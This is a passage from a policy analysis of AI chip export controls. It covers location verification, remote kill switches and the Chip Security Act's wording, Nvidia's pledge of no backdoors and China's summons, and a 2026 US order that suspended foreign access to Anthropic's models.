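In a footnote, IAPS raises the need for a clock. The server can do all the timing for a location report, but a chip that locks itself may have to measure the time since it last passed a check. A usage counter like the one in Petrie's licensing designs might work instead.

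With these parts in place, each successful check works as a short-term licence for the chip, and whoever runs the servers becomes the authorizer. The operator could covertly refuse a licence by recording a false delay, making it seem that a chip in Abu Dhabi might be in Iran. An intruder could do the same. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 km.

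A grace period would protect owners from some errors. Suppose a country has 50,000 chips, each passes its daily check 99% of the time, and the failures are random. If one failure locked a chip, about 500 would lock every day. If a chip locked only after seven failures in a row, the country could expect to lose none. But if a cable is severed, or the operator decides to fail the chips, every chip fails every day, and the grace period gives the country a week before they all lock.

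Several proposals already combine location reporting with locking. IAPS's list of responses to a failed location check begins with "region locking" that disables the chip completely, which IAPS compares to printers that reject ink cartridges sold for another region. A milder version would slow the connections between chips until the owner explained the failure. The proposals from O'Gara and colleagues and *The Closing Window*, described earlier, also combine reporting with locking.

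The idea has also had support in Congress from the start. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster's original plan would have had regulators write rules both for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, and that the second part would be harder to build. The Chip Security Act would require only tracking. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch. But Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and someone would have to verify the licence before the chips could connect.

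This history makes it reasonable to fear that reporting will lead to locking, but that outcome isn't inevitable. Ansari treats verification and enforcement as separate kinds of control, and someone would have to decide to build and switch on the extra parts needed for locking. Good reporting could also weaken the case for a lock. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which chips abroad to investigate first. Location checks would let BIS set aside the chips that very probably haven't been smuggled. If investigators then caught more smugglers before the chips reached China, Congress might see less need to disable chips.

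However, location reporting is least useful for the chips that most worry American officials, which are those smuggled into China. American inspectors can visit a warehouse in Malaysia but can hardly raid a data centre in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if the software showed smuggled chips in China, Nvidia would have no way to switch them off. A published list of thousands of such chips, all still running, would be a strong argument for adding a remote off switch. The switch would probably go into every chip of that model, including those in friendly countries.

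The open code of Fleet Intelligence would not protect those countries, because the agent only reads data and a lock would have to be installed elsewhere, most likely in the firmware. A buyer that wants chips that only report therefore needs the right to refuse firmware updates without losing its warranty or access to new chips. Petrie's 2024 proposal would take away that right.

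## The Chip Security Act and its kill-switch clause

The Chip Security Act would have the U.S. Commerce Department require a check on whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have ended up somewhere forbidden. Recent versions also say that the Act doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch. This is much weaker than the ban on kill switches that supporters say the Act contains. Commerce might still require one under its other powers, and a chip company could add one voluntarily. An actual ban would help reassure a buyer who fears that location reporting will lead to kill switches.

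### Where the bill stands

As of December 5, 2026, the Act was not yet law, but Congress seemed likely to pass it soon. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025. Its companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), is dated a week earlier. The Act has supporters in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

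The Chip Security Act's backers want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Huizenga also drafted it as an amendment to the previous year's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law then. In July 2026 the House passed its version of this year's bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

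The Act also gained ground in the Senate that month. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators would add it to a package of changes to the defence bill, along with two other bills aimed at China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment there. China's government condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

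Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

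The Act will probably be in the final bill, but its exact wording is uncertain. Negotiators may have changed the kill-switch clause since Huizenga offered a detailed version in June, and a change of one or two words could matter a great deal.

### How the text changed

The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have given Commerce 180 days to require a location verification mechanism on every covered chip before export. It would also have had Commerce study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, but it did not require such modifications. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law) interpreted the quoted phrase to mean slowing the chips down or giving them a kill switch.

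The version that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is more cautious:

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
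| When companies report to BIS | When they have "credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place or that someone has tampered with it | Possibly whenever a check fails to clear a chip, after time for repairs |
| What Commerce studies next | Checking a chip's workload, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips | Ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" |

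The June text allows checks that don't involve the chip. It lists on-site audits, written statements that a company has accounted for all its chips, timing checks like those described earlier, and any other method that Commerce finds convincing. A data centre in Bengaluru whose owner distrusts American firmware could in principle satisfy the Act by letting auditors in. A year earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which leaves room for measures outside the chip.

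However, Commerce would choose the method, not the owner, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who is not a lawyer and wants a stricter law, also objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out first, so Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice, as with nuclear inspections. These would catch more smugglers, but a government might find surprise visits on Washington's behalf harder to accept than a timing check.

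Commerce would also have more say over how strict the requirement is. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce will send to Congress. If Commerce recommended only audits and written statements, nothing new would have to run on the chips. But a later administration might prefer firmware, and the text would let it vary the method by region and by company.

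The June text is harder on honest owners in one respect. The 2025 bill required companies to report evidence that something had gone wrong, but the June text would also let Commerce make them report a mere failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be. A slow connection could then lead to a report even if nobody suspects the chip's owner of anything. A report would not stop the chip, and Commerce would have to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.

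### What the clause rules out

The kill-switch clause is the first item under "Rules of construction", a list of rules for how courts and officials should read the law. Under the clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means much the same as a region lock.

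Supporters describe this as a guarantee. CAIS Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from another advocacy group that backs the bill, told members of Congress that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms will not affect how chips work. But the clause limits only what the Act orders Commerce to do. Congress could have written a stronger one in several ways:

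| Wording | Effect on Commerce | Effect on chip companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require an off-switch (the June text) | It has no duty to require one | None |
| Nothing in the Act authorizes Commerce to require an off-switch | It gains no new power to require one, but keeps its older powers | None |
| Commerce may not require an off-switch under any law | It can't require one | They may still add one |
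| Nobody may export a chip with an off-switch | It can't require one for exports | They can't put one in exported chips |

According to CAIS Action Fund's own account of the clause, nobody may construe the bill as "requiring" such mechanisms, but that wording doesn't forbid them.

The difference between a duty and a power matters for later improvements to the mechanisms. Under the June text, Commerce must assess whether to strengthen the first mechanisms within two years of the Act becoming law, and must repeat the assessment each year for three more years. Each assessment must examine, among other things, methods of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, such as chip licences. If Commerce decides that a stronger mechanism is appropriate, it "may" require that mechanism on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment.

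If the Commerce Department wanted an off-switch, it could argue that the kill-switch clause doesn't apply because "may" gives it a choice rather than a direction. The text also requires Commerce to estimate how each method would affect a chip's performance, which suggests that Congress expects some methods to reduce performance.

There is a good argument against this reading, and a court might well find it more convincing. The specific methods in the text's definition of a chip security mechanism all help locate chips, and none of them disables a chip. It would be odd for Congress to specify that the Act does not direct kill switches, and then let Commerce impose them a few years later through a general phrase about unauthorized use. An estimate of the effect on performance also makes sense for harmless software, which still uses a little computing power.

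But a buyer might have trouble getting a court to decide. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's work, has a section that exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, and the June text applies that section to the new rules. Some challenges are still possible, but they are harder to win.

If the president signed the Act on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to propose rules by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028 and the last by the end of 2031, so Commerce could add requirements as late as 2033. By the estimates given earlier, hardware off-switches would become practical while Commerce was reviewing its options.

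### Other powers and the vendor's own choice

Commerce might not need the Act to require offline licensing. BIS can already attach conditions to export licences, and one proposal covered earlier would make offline licensing such a condition. The kill-switch clause covers only "this section", so it does not affect those conditions. Another item in the same list preserves the enforcement powers that Commerce and other agencies have under the 2018 law or any other. A buyer in Riyadh could be offered chips on the condition that they need a new chip licence every month, and the clause would give the buyer no clear ground for objecting.

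The clause would still carry some political weight. Members of Congress who voted for the Act after supporters told them it forbade kill switches would probably object if Commerce demanded one the next year. Companies could also cite the clause as evidence of what Congress wanted. That might deter a cautious administration in ordinary times, but it would matter less to one that regarded a foreign dispute as an emergency.

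Chip companies have even more freedom, because the clause applies only to the Secretary. Nvidia or AMD could put a remote lock in its firmware for commercial reasons without breaking the Act. A company could also add one after a private request from officials, which would leave no formal requirement to challenge. A foreign buyer could get protection against this only from its contract or its own country's laws.

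A later Congress could also change the rules, for example by passing the stricter bill on chip licences that Foster plans. Neither the clause nor an outright ban could prevent that, since Congress can always repeal its own laws.

Two other provisions limit what the Act itself can lead to. Under the first, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to mandate location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. Petrie's security blocks, which designers would have to build into the chip, therefore go far beyond what the Act orders. The second requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. Neither provision offers much protection against a firmware lock, because a company can deliver one without changing the hardware, and officials could argue that a well-made lock is secure.

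### What the Act would mean for foreign owners

The Act would apply to covered chips sent to any foreign country, including friendly ones. Chips inside the United States would not need the checks, so an American company could run a million chips in Texas without them, while a hospital network in Lisbon would need them for a few hundred. Some foreign buyers will see a double standard, even though a law about exports would only apply to exports. Because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a large share of the world's chips would probably not be subject to the checks.

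American companies might also find the checks easier to satisfy abroad. The June text accepts written statements from companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and any other organization that Commerce considers reliable. An American cloud company in Frankfurt could vouch for its own chips if it kept secure control of them, while a German competitor would have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable or accept audits or timing checks. Commerce might approve many foreign companies, but the text doesn't require it to.

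Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current end user. This would give legal backing to the kind of central register that IAPS proposed. Commerce could demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or physically guarding chips bound for a foreign country. Anyone who broke the rules would be violating the 2018 export-control law. The text does not define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the record would list only the company running the data centre or also a ministry that rents chips from it.

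The main requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it to a new owner, so a country could keep running the chips it already has without adding anything to them. But the power to verify a chip's location and ownership covers any chip that "has been exported", which could include chips that arrived before the Act. A buyer that avoided new American purchases might therefore still appear in the record.

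Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, so a company there might be unable to satisfy both BIS and its own government. The June text directs Commerce to explain how its rules can work in places with data-localization or privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws call for a different approach. Commerce could, for example, accept a local audit instead of a stream of readings sent to an American server. This flexibility applies only to how the checks are done, and the text exempts no country from them.

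A friendly state could also become a "destination of concern", which means any country under a US arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary". If the Secretary added Malaysia, the checks would have to cover chips diverted there as well as to China, and Malaysian owners would need some way to show that their own chips had arrived legally. The text requires consultation with other departments on many points but doesn't mention any for this decision.

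The waiver is designed to protect American chip companies and would help buyers only indirectly. Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A sovereignty objection from the Indian government would not be enough. But if India and several other countries began buying large numbers of Huawei chips, Commerce would have a much stronger case for a waiver.

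The Act could also lead to looser export rules, which many buyers would value more than anything else in it. Within 210 days, Commerce must send Congress any recommendations it has for giving countries more flexibility if their chips include security mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues described this bargain, but the Act would make only the checks compulsory, within a year. Commerce could recommend no relief, or recommend some and never grant it.

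The text would again require Commerce to report any recommendations for easing export rules, this time for chips with the stronger mechanisms that might come later. A Gulf state might accept location reporting in 2027, see no improvement in its export terms, and then hear in 2029 that better terms were available for chips with a stronger mechanism. If that mechanism were an off-switch, the state could find it hard to refuse, even if Commerce had never formally required one.

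### The argument about foreign trust

Two American technology trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet, have argued that the Act would make foreign customers trust American chips less. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that a system able to track chips anywhere in the world could introduce new security weaknesses. A foreign customer might therefore fear both the American government and anyone who broke into the tracking system.

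Trade groups represent companies that would have to pay for the checks, and an argument about foreign trust is more appealing than one about costs. They also have reason to exaggerate how easily customers could switch to non-American chips. Nearly all the leading designers are American, so a buyer that distrusts American chips may still have to buy them.

CAIS Action Fund replies that opposition to the Act rests on misconceptions. It says that it supports the Act because it doesn't want backdoors, kill switches or spyware in chips either. The Act does not require a kill switch, so the reply is effective against the claim that it does. But the reply doesn't address a buyer's worry about what Commerce or a vendor might do later with powers that the Act leaves in place.

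A better defense of the Act is that it can work without changing the chip. If Commerce let trusted buyers rely on audits and written statements, their chips would be no easier to disable than before. Faisal notes that Nvidia already requires some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track chips for US government audits. For these companies, the Act might do little extra harm to trust, and public rules on what the government may collect could be better than a private arrangement between Washington and Nvidia.

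This reply depends on how Commerce uses its discretion, which foreign buyers can't control. Early drafts of the Act acknowledged their interests. Huizenga's 2025 draft for the defence bill opened by saying that the United States could "foster goodwill" by supplying allies and partners with advanced computing, but the June text has no such opening. The Act's supporters say they don't want to require an off-switch. If they want to reassure allies, they could replace "direct the Secretary to" with a plain statement that Commerce may not require one under any law.

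## Nvidia's pledge of no kill switches and China's summons

A buyer that gets no firm promise from Congress might look for one from the manufacturer. In August 2025, just after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track and turn off one of its chips from abroad, the company said publicly that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. This is probably true of the chips Nvidia sells today, but the company could add an off-switch to many of them with an update.

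### The summons

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with US export restrictions. Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring an export licence, and in mid-July Nvidia said that officials would start granting licences. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company over the chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the official account, reported that the CAC wanted an explanation and supporting documents.

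News reports differed on what the regulator had alleged. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the CAC asserted that the H20 had a backdoor, meaning a hidden way round its normal security, because the chip had tracking and remote shutdown technologies built in. The notice itself was vaguer. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies "are already mature", which does not establish that the H20 contained them. The notice did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

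The notice also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links this to a bipartisan bill from May 2025, evidently the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America notes that lawmakers said the technology already existed when they introduced the bill. They were roughly right about tracking, since Nvidia had location software by the end of that year. But calling remote shutdown "mature" was an exaggeration, since nobody had announced even a basic firmware version of it.

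Nvidia denied the allegation at once. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), a spokesperson said that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Within a week, David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, published a longer reply on the company's blog. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Reber may not have been the best person to reassure Beijing, because he had spent more than 10 years in technology and security roles for the US government, according to Nvidia's profile page *David Reber Jr.*

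### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure, that attackers would exploit it, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. The post describes kill switches as controls that can disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". A lock that a buyer accepted in a purchase contract might not fit that description, but the post also objects to any hard-wired switch beyond the user's control, which would cover most of the designs in this debate.

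The argument about a single point of failure starts from defence in depth, the standard security engineering principle that a system should have several layers of protection so that no one fault can bring it down. A kill switch conflicts with this principle because it is designed to let one decision stop the whole system.

This is a good objection to a simple stop command that anyone with the right key can send. It applies less well to Petrie's licensing design, which could require several independent parties to sign each chip licence, and in which a thief with the key could not use it to stop lawful chips. Nvidia's chips also already have a single point of failure, because anyone who could sign firmware as Nvidia and persuade owners to install it could stop their chips. Even so, a licensing service is one more thing that can fail, and a data centre without one avoids that risk.

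In its post, Nvidia warns that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, and recalls how quickly the industry dealt with Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental processor flaws that became public in 2018. But the main proposals for AI chips are not secret. Petrie published the licensing design, and its security depends on protecting a key, as online banking does, rather than on hiding the mechanism.

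The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have kept a way to recover each chip's keys so it could listen to encrypted calls. Nvidia says researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system. However, the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, mainly helped users avoid surveillance. Each call carried a block of data that let the government recover the key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. A user could try about 65,000 fake blocks until one passed, and then make a call the government could not decrypt. This suggests that smugglers might defeat a badly designed off-switch, but it is weaker evidence that hackers could turn a switch against its owner.

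Nvidia's own history is better evidence for its warning. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and stole internal files. The files it leaked included two certificates for signing software. Both had expired, but other criminals still used them to make malware look as though it came from Nvidia.

The claim about trust is the hardest to answer, because better engineering does little for a buyer who objects to the authorizer having the power to disable its chips. Supporters of off-switches can reply that buyers have few alternatives, or that built-in controls might lead to looser export rules. But both replies concern sales, and a government can keep buying chips it distrusts while paying to develop replacements.

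China's reaction seems to support Nvidia. A bill that required only tracking and some talk of remote shutdown were enough to make a Chinese regulator question a chip with no known kill switch. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about Nvidia served that goal. The summons is therefore better evidence of how a rival will use the issue than of how India or Germany would react to a real switch.

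The post also lists systems in which people rely on Nvidia's chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. Most proposals cover only data-centre AI chips, so they would not affect these systems. But a hospital that sent its scans to a data centre for analysis would still depend on chips with a kill switch.

### The comparison with a lost phone

People who favour off-switches often point out that owners can already lock or erase a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replies that these are optional software features under the user's control. The comparison is still a fair answer to part of Nvidia's case, because Apple runs a remote lock for an enormous number of iPhones and attackers have not disabled them all at once. In 2014 criminals locked some Australians' iPhones and demanded a ransom, but they apparently needed each victim's password, so dividing control among millions of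 owners limited the damage.

AI chips could have the same kind of lock as phones. A phone lock is acceptable because it doesn't work against the owner's wishes, and a data centre in Bengaluru might likewise welcome a way to disable stolen chips if only the data centre could use it. But such a lock would not help enforce export controls, because a smuggler who buys chips through a front company owns them and would leave them unlocked. An off-switch can stop smuggling only if it works against the owner's wishes.

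Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some dealers do fit remote immobilizers, as Doctorow described, and borrowers accept them because they have not finished paying for the car. A state that has paid for its chips in full does not have that reason to accept a kill switch.

Nvidia's emphasis on optional, user-controlled software is now less convincing. In less than a year, the company changed Fleet Intelligence, the location software described earlier, from an option to a requirement for foreign cloud companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records feed into BIS audits. The requirement does not break Nvidia's pledge, because Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip, but it shows buyers how quickly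 a voluntary feature may become a condition of doing business, particularly when Nvidia is under pressure from Congress.

### What Nvidia can already do to a sold chip

Nvidia already has several ways to change or limit how its products work. They differ in whether they would affect a data centre that refused all further updates:

| Control | What Nvidia could do with it | Effect on a data centre that refuses updates |
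|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Write a new version that slows or stops the chip | None, unless the installed version already has a lock |
| Driver updates | Release a driver that won't run certain chips or programs | None at first, but newer software may need newer drivers |
| vGPU licences | Decline to renew a subscription | The software slows down once the licence runs out |
| Limiter present at sale | Restrict a particular kind of work from the first day | The limit stays in place |

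Firmware would be the most powerful way to disable chips remotely, because an owner who installed a version containing a lock could not go back to an older one on a chip like the H100. But Nvidia has no known way to force an update onto a machine, since an administrator has to install it and can refuse.

Driver updates are harder to refuse. The driver is the program through which the rest of the computer uses the chip. Security fixes arrive in new drivers, which new versions of AI software often need. Nvidia's driver packages also include some of the firmware that the chip loads when it starts, so an administrator who wants only a bug fix may get new firmware with it. A data centre could stop updating its drivers and keep its chips running for years, but it would gradually lose access to new software and become easier to hack. A ministry that rents chips from an American cloud company would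 not have this choice, because the cloud company decides when to update.

Nvidia's vGPU software is the closest thing in its current range to a chip licence. It divides one chip among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer and has to get a licence from a server. According to Nvidia's licensing documentation, an unlicensed virtual machine works normally for 20 minutes after it starts. The software then caps its graphics at 15 frames a second. After a day the cap drops to three, which is 5% of normal speed for a display that usually runs at 60. The software also limits the chip's resources, so some programs may not run properly.

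This control works without an update, so it could affect a data centre that had stopped accepting updates. But it has two limits that Petrie's designs would not have. First, customers can run the licence server in their own building without a live connection to Nvidia, although they still have to renew a subscription eventually. Second, the control restricts the vGPU software, not the chip. An owner who lost the licence could remove that software and give each job a whole chip, which would waste some capacity but keep the data centre working.

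The limiter on cryptocurrency mining was part of the product from the start. In February 2021, when miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to get them, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another to stop miners from removing the limit. Nvidia later added limiters to newly made versions of other cards, but said it would not slow cards it had already sold.

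The mining limiter did not work for long. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some machines, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed. Still, the limiter showed that Nvidia could make a chip identify a particular kind of work and slow it down, with no internet connection and no action by anyone after the sale. A similar limiter for AI training would be harder to design, because training a permitted model looks much like training a forbidden one. If a chip came with one already installed, the owner could not avoid it by refusing updates.

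None of these controls is a secret remote kill switch. Nvidia announced the mining limiter and openly sells vGPU licences, and customers install the updates themselves. The pledge is therefore reasonably accurate about present products. It is a much weaker guarantee about future ones, because it was made in a blog post rather than a contract and Nvidia controls the firmware that would carry any lock.

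### Proving that no switch exists

The CAC asked Nvidia for documents, but it is hard to say what documents could have proved that the company's chips had no kill switch. Such a proof would have to rule out every place where a switch could be and every signal that might trigger it, whereas an engineer can prove that a switch exists by triggering it.

Testing can rule out some designs. If a laboratory ran an H20 in a shielded room for a year and the chip kept working, that would show it did not need a new licence more than once a year. But the test would not find a switch triggered by a secret message. If the message contained a random 128-bit number, a laboratory trying a trillion numbers a second would need around 10^19 years to try them all.

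Taking chips apart also has limits, because an examination that destroys one chip can't prove that the next is the same. Researchers showed in 2013 that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which ordinary optical inspection would miss. A laboratory would have a better chance of finding such changes if it could compare the chip with its full design, but Nvidia would be very reluctant to give its most valuable secrets to a foreign government.

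The commercial certificates on Nvidia's *Security and Compliance* page include India's AEO and the American CTPAT, which concern the security of goods in transit, and CAIQ, which measures a cloud provider's controls. A buyer might reasonably want all three, but none involves searching a chip for hidden circuits.

Open firmware would help more. Nvidia published the source code of its main Linux driver component in 2022, but the firmware on the chip's control processor remains closed. If Nvidia published that source code too, experts in any country could search it for a lock. They would also need to compile it and check that the result matched the firmware on their chips, because Nvidia could publish one version and ship another. Even then, they could not detect hidden circuits from the code, and they would have to repeat the examination for each update.

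Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard it is to verify equipment even with the manufacturer's cooperation. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where specialists, supervised by British officials, examined its telecoms equipment and source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the specialists could not confirm that the code they had read was the code in use. They found much poor engineering, which British officials did not attribute to the Chinese state. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after American sanctions cast doubt on the company's supply of chips.

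A government that can't get proof that its chips have no hidden switch can still limit what one could do. As far as anyone has shown, a chip in a server has no internet link of its own, so a remote command would have to pass through equipment that the owner controls. The owner can block the obvious routes by disconnecting the data centre and refusing updates. This would suit a defence ministry running its own models, but not a public cloud, whose customers constantly upload programs and data that could contain the trigger. A disconnected chip could also have a built-in expiry date, although a long test with the clock set forward might reveal it.

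An audit combined with control over updates would be worth having for most friendly buyers, because it would make a secret switch riskier for Nvidia to install and more likely to be discovered. It would not satisfy a government that already assumed bad faith, as Beijing probably did.

### What China did next

China began discouraging the use of Nvidia's chips without waiting for proof that they contained kill switches. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese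 AI chips, and that projects in early stages would have to remove foreign ones.

These orders went well beyond the original complaint. The November guidance applied to foreign AI chips in general, whether or not anyone suspected them of having a kill switch, so industrial policy probably mattered at least as much as security. China could reject foreign chips because Huawei and other Chinese companies could supply some of what it needed. A Gulf state or an Indian cloud company that rejected Nvidia on the same grounds would have to buy from another American company or from Huawei. The American company would be no better able to prove that its chips had no kill switch, and Huawei would face the same suspicion about Beijing.

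### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could have repeated the pledge when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, but his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), does not mention kill switches or backdoors. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* does not include them in its list of the main points from the nearly four-hour hearing either. Senators concentrated on whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, particularly through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

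The omission does not mean much, because senators who wanted to know why Nvidia had not kept better control of its chips were unlikely to welcome a speech against controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

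Huang's actual words matter more to a foreign buyer. He promises to share information with the US government and presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling. He also says that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". Any American company would have to say the same, and Nvidia can say it while publicly opposing kill switches. But if Congress passed Foster's stricter bill on chip licences, Nvidia would have to build a lock or stop selling its advanced chips.

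## The June 2026 order that cut foreign access to Anthropic's models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, six months before Huang told senators that Nvidia's job was to comply with US policy, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and they became available again on July 1. Politicians in several countries called this a kill switch. The order shows that the US government will interrupt a service that friendly countries use, but no foreign owner lost the use of a chip.

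### The order and its legal basis

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order as a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get an export licence to send or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to an excerpt printed by News Times (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

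Officials call this an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something the published rules let it send freely. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed this order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

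*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The 2018 export-control law lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says nobody had previously used these powers to cover all foreigners worldwide.

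Lawyers disagreed about whether the powers apply to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and which customers use over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never receives the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless finds the legal authority plausible. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, which Commerce withdrew a week later.

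### Who lost access

The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Allied governments seem to have had no notice. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described them as "flat-footed". The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and received an offer in early June, but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain received no exemption, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release. When the British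 government asked for one, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

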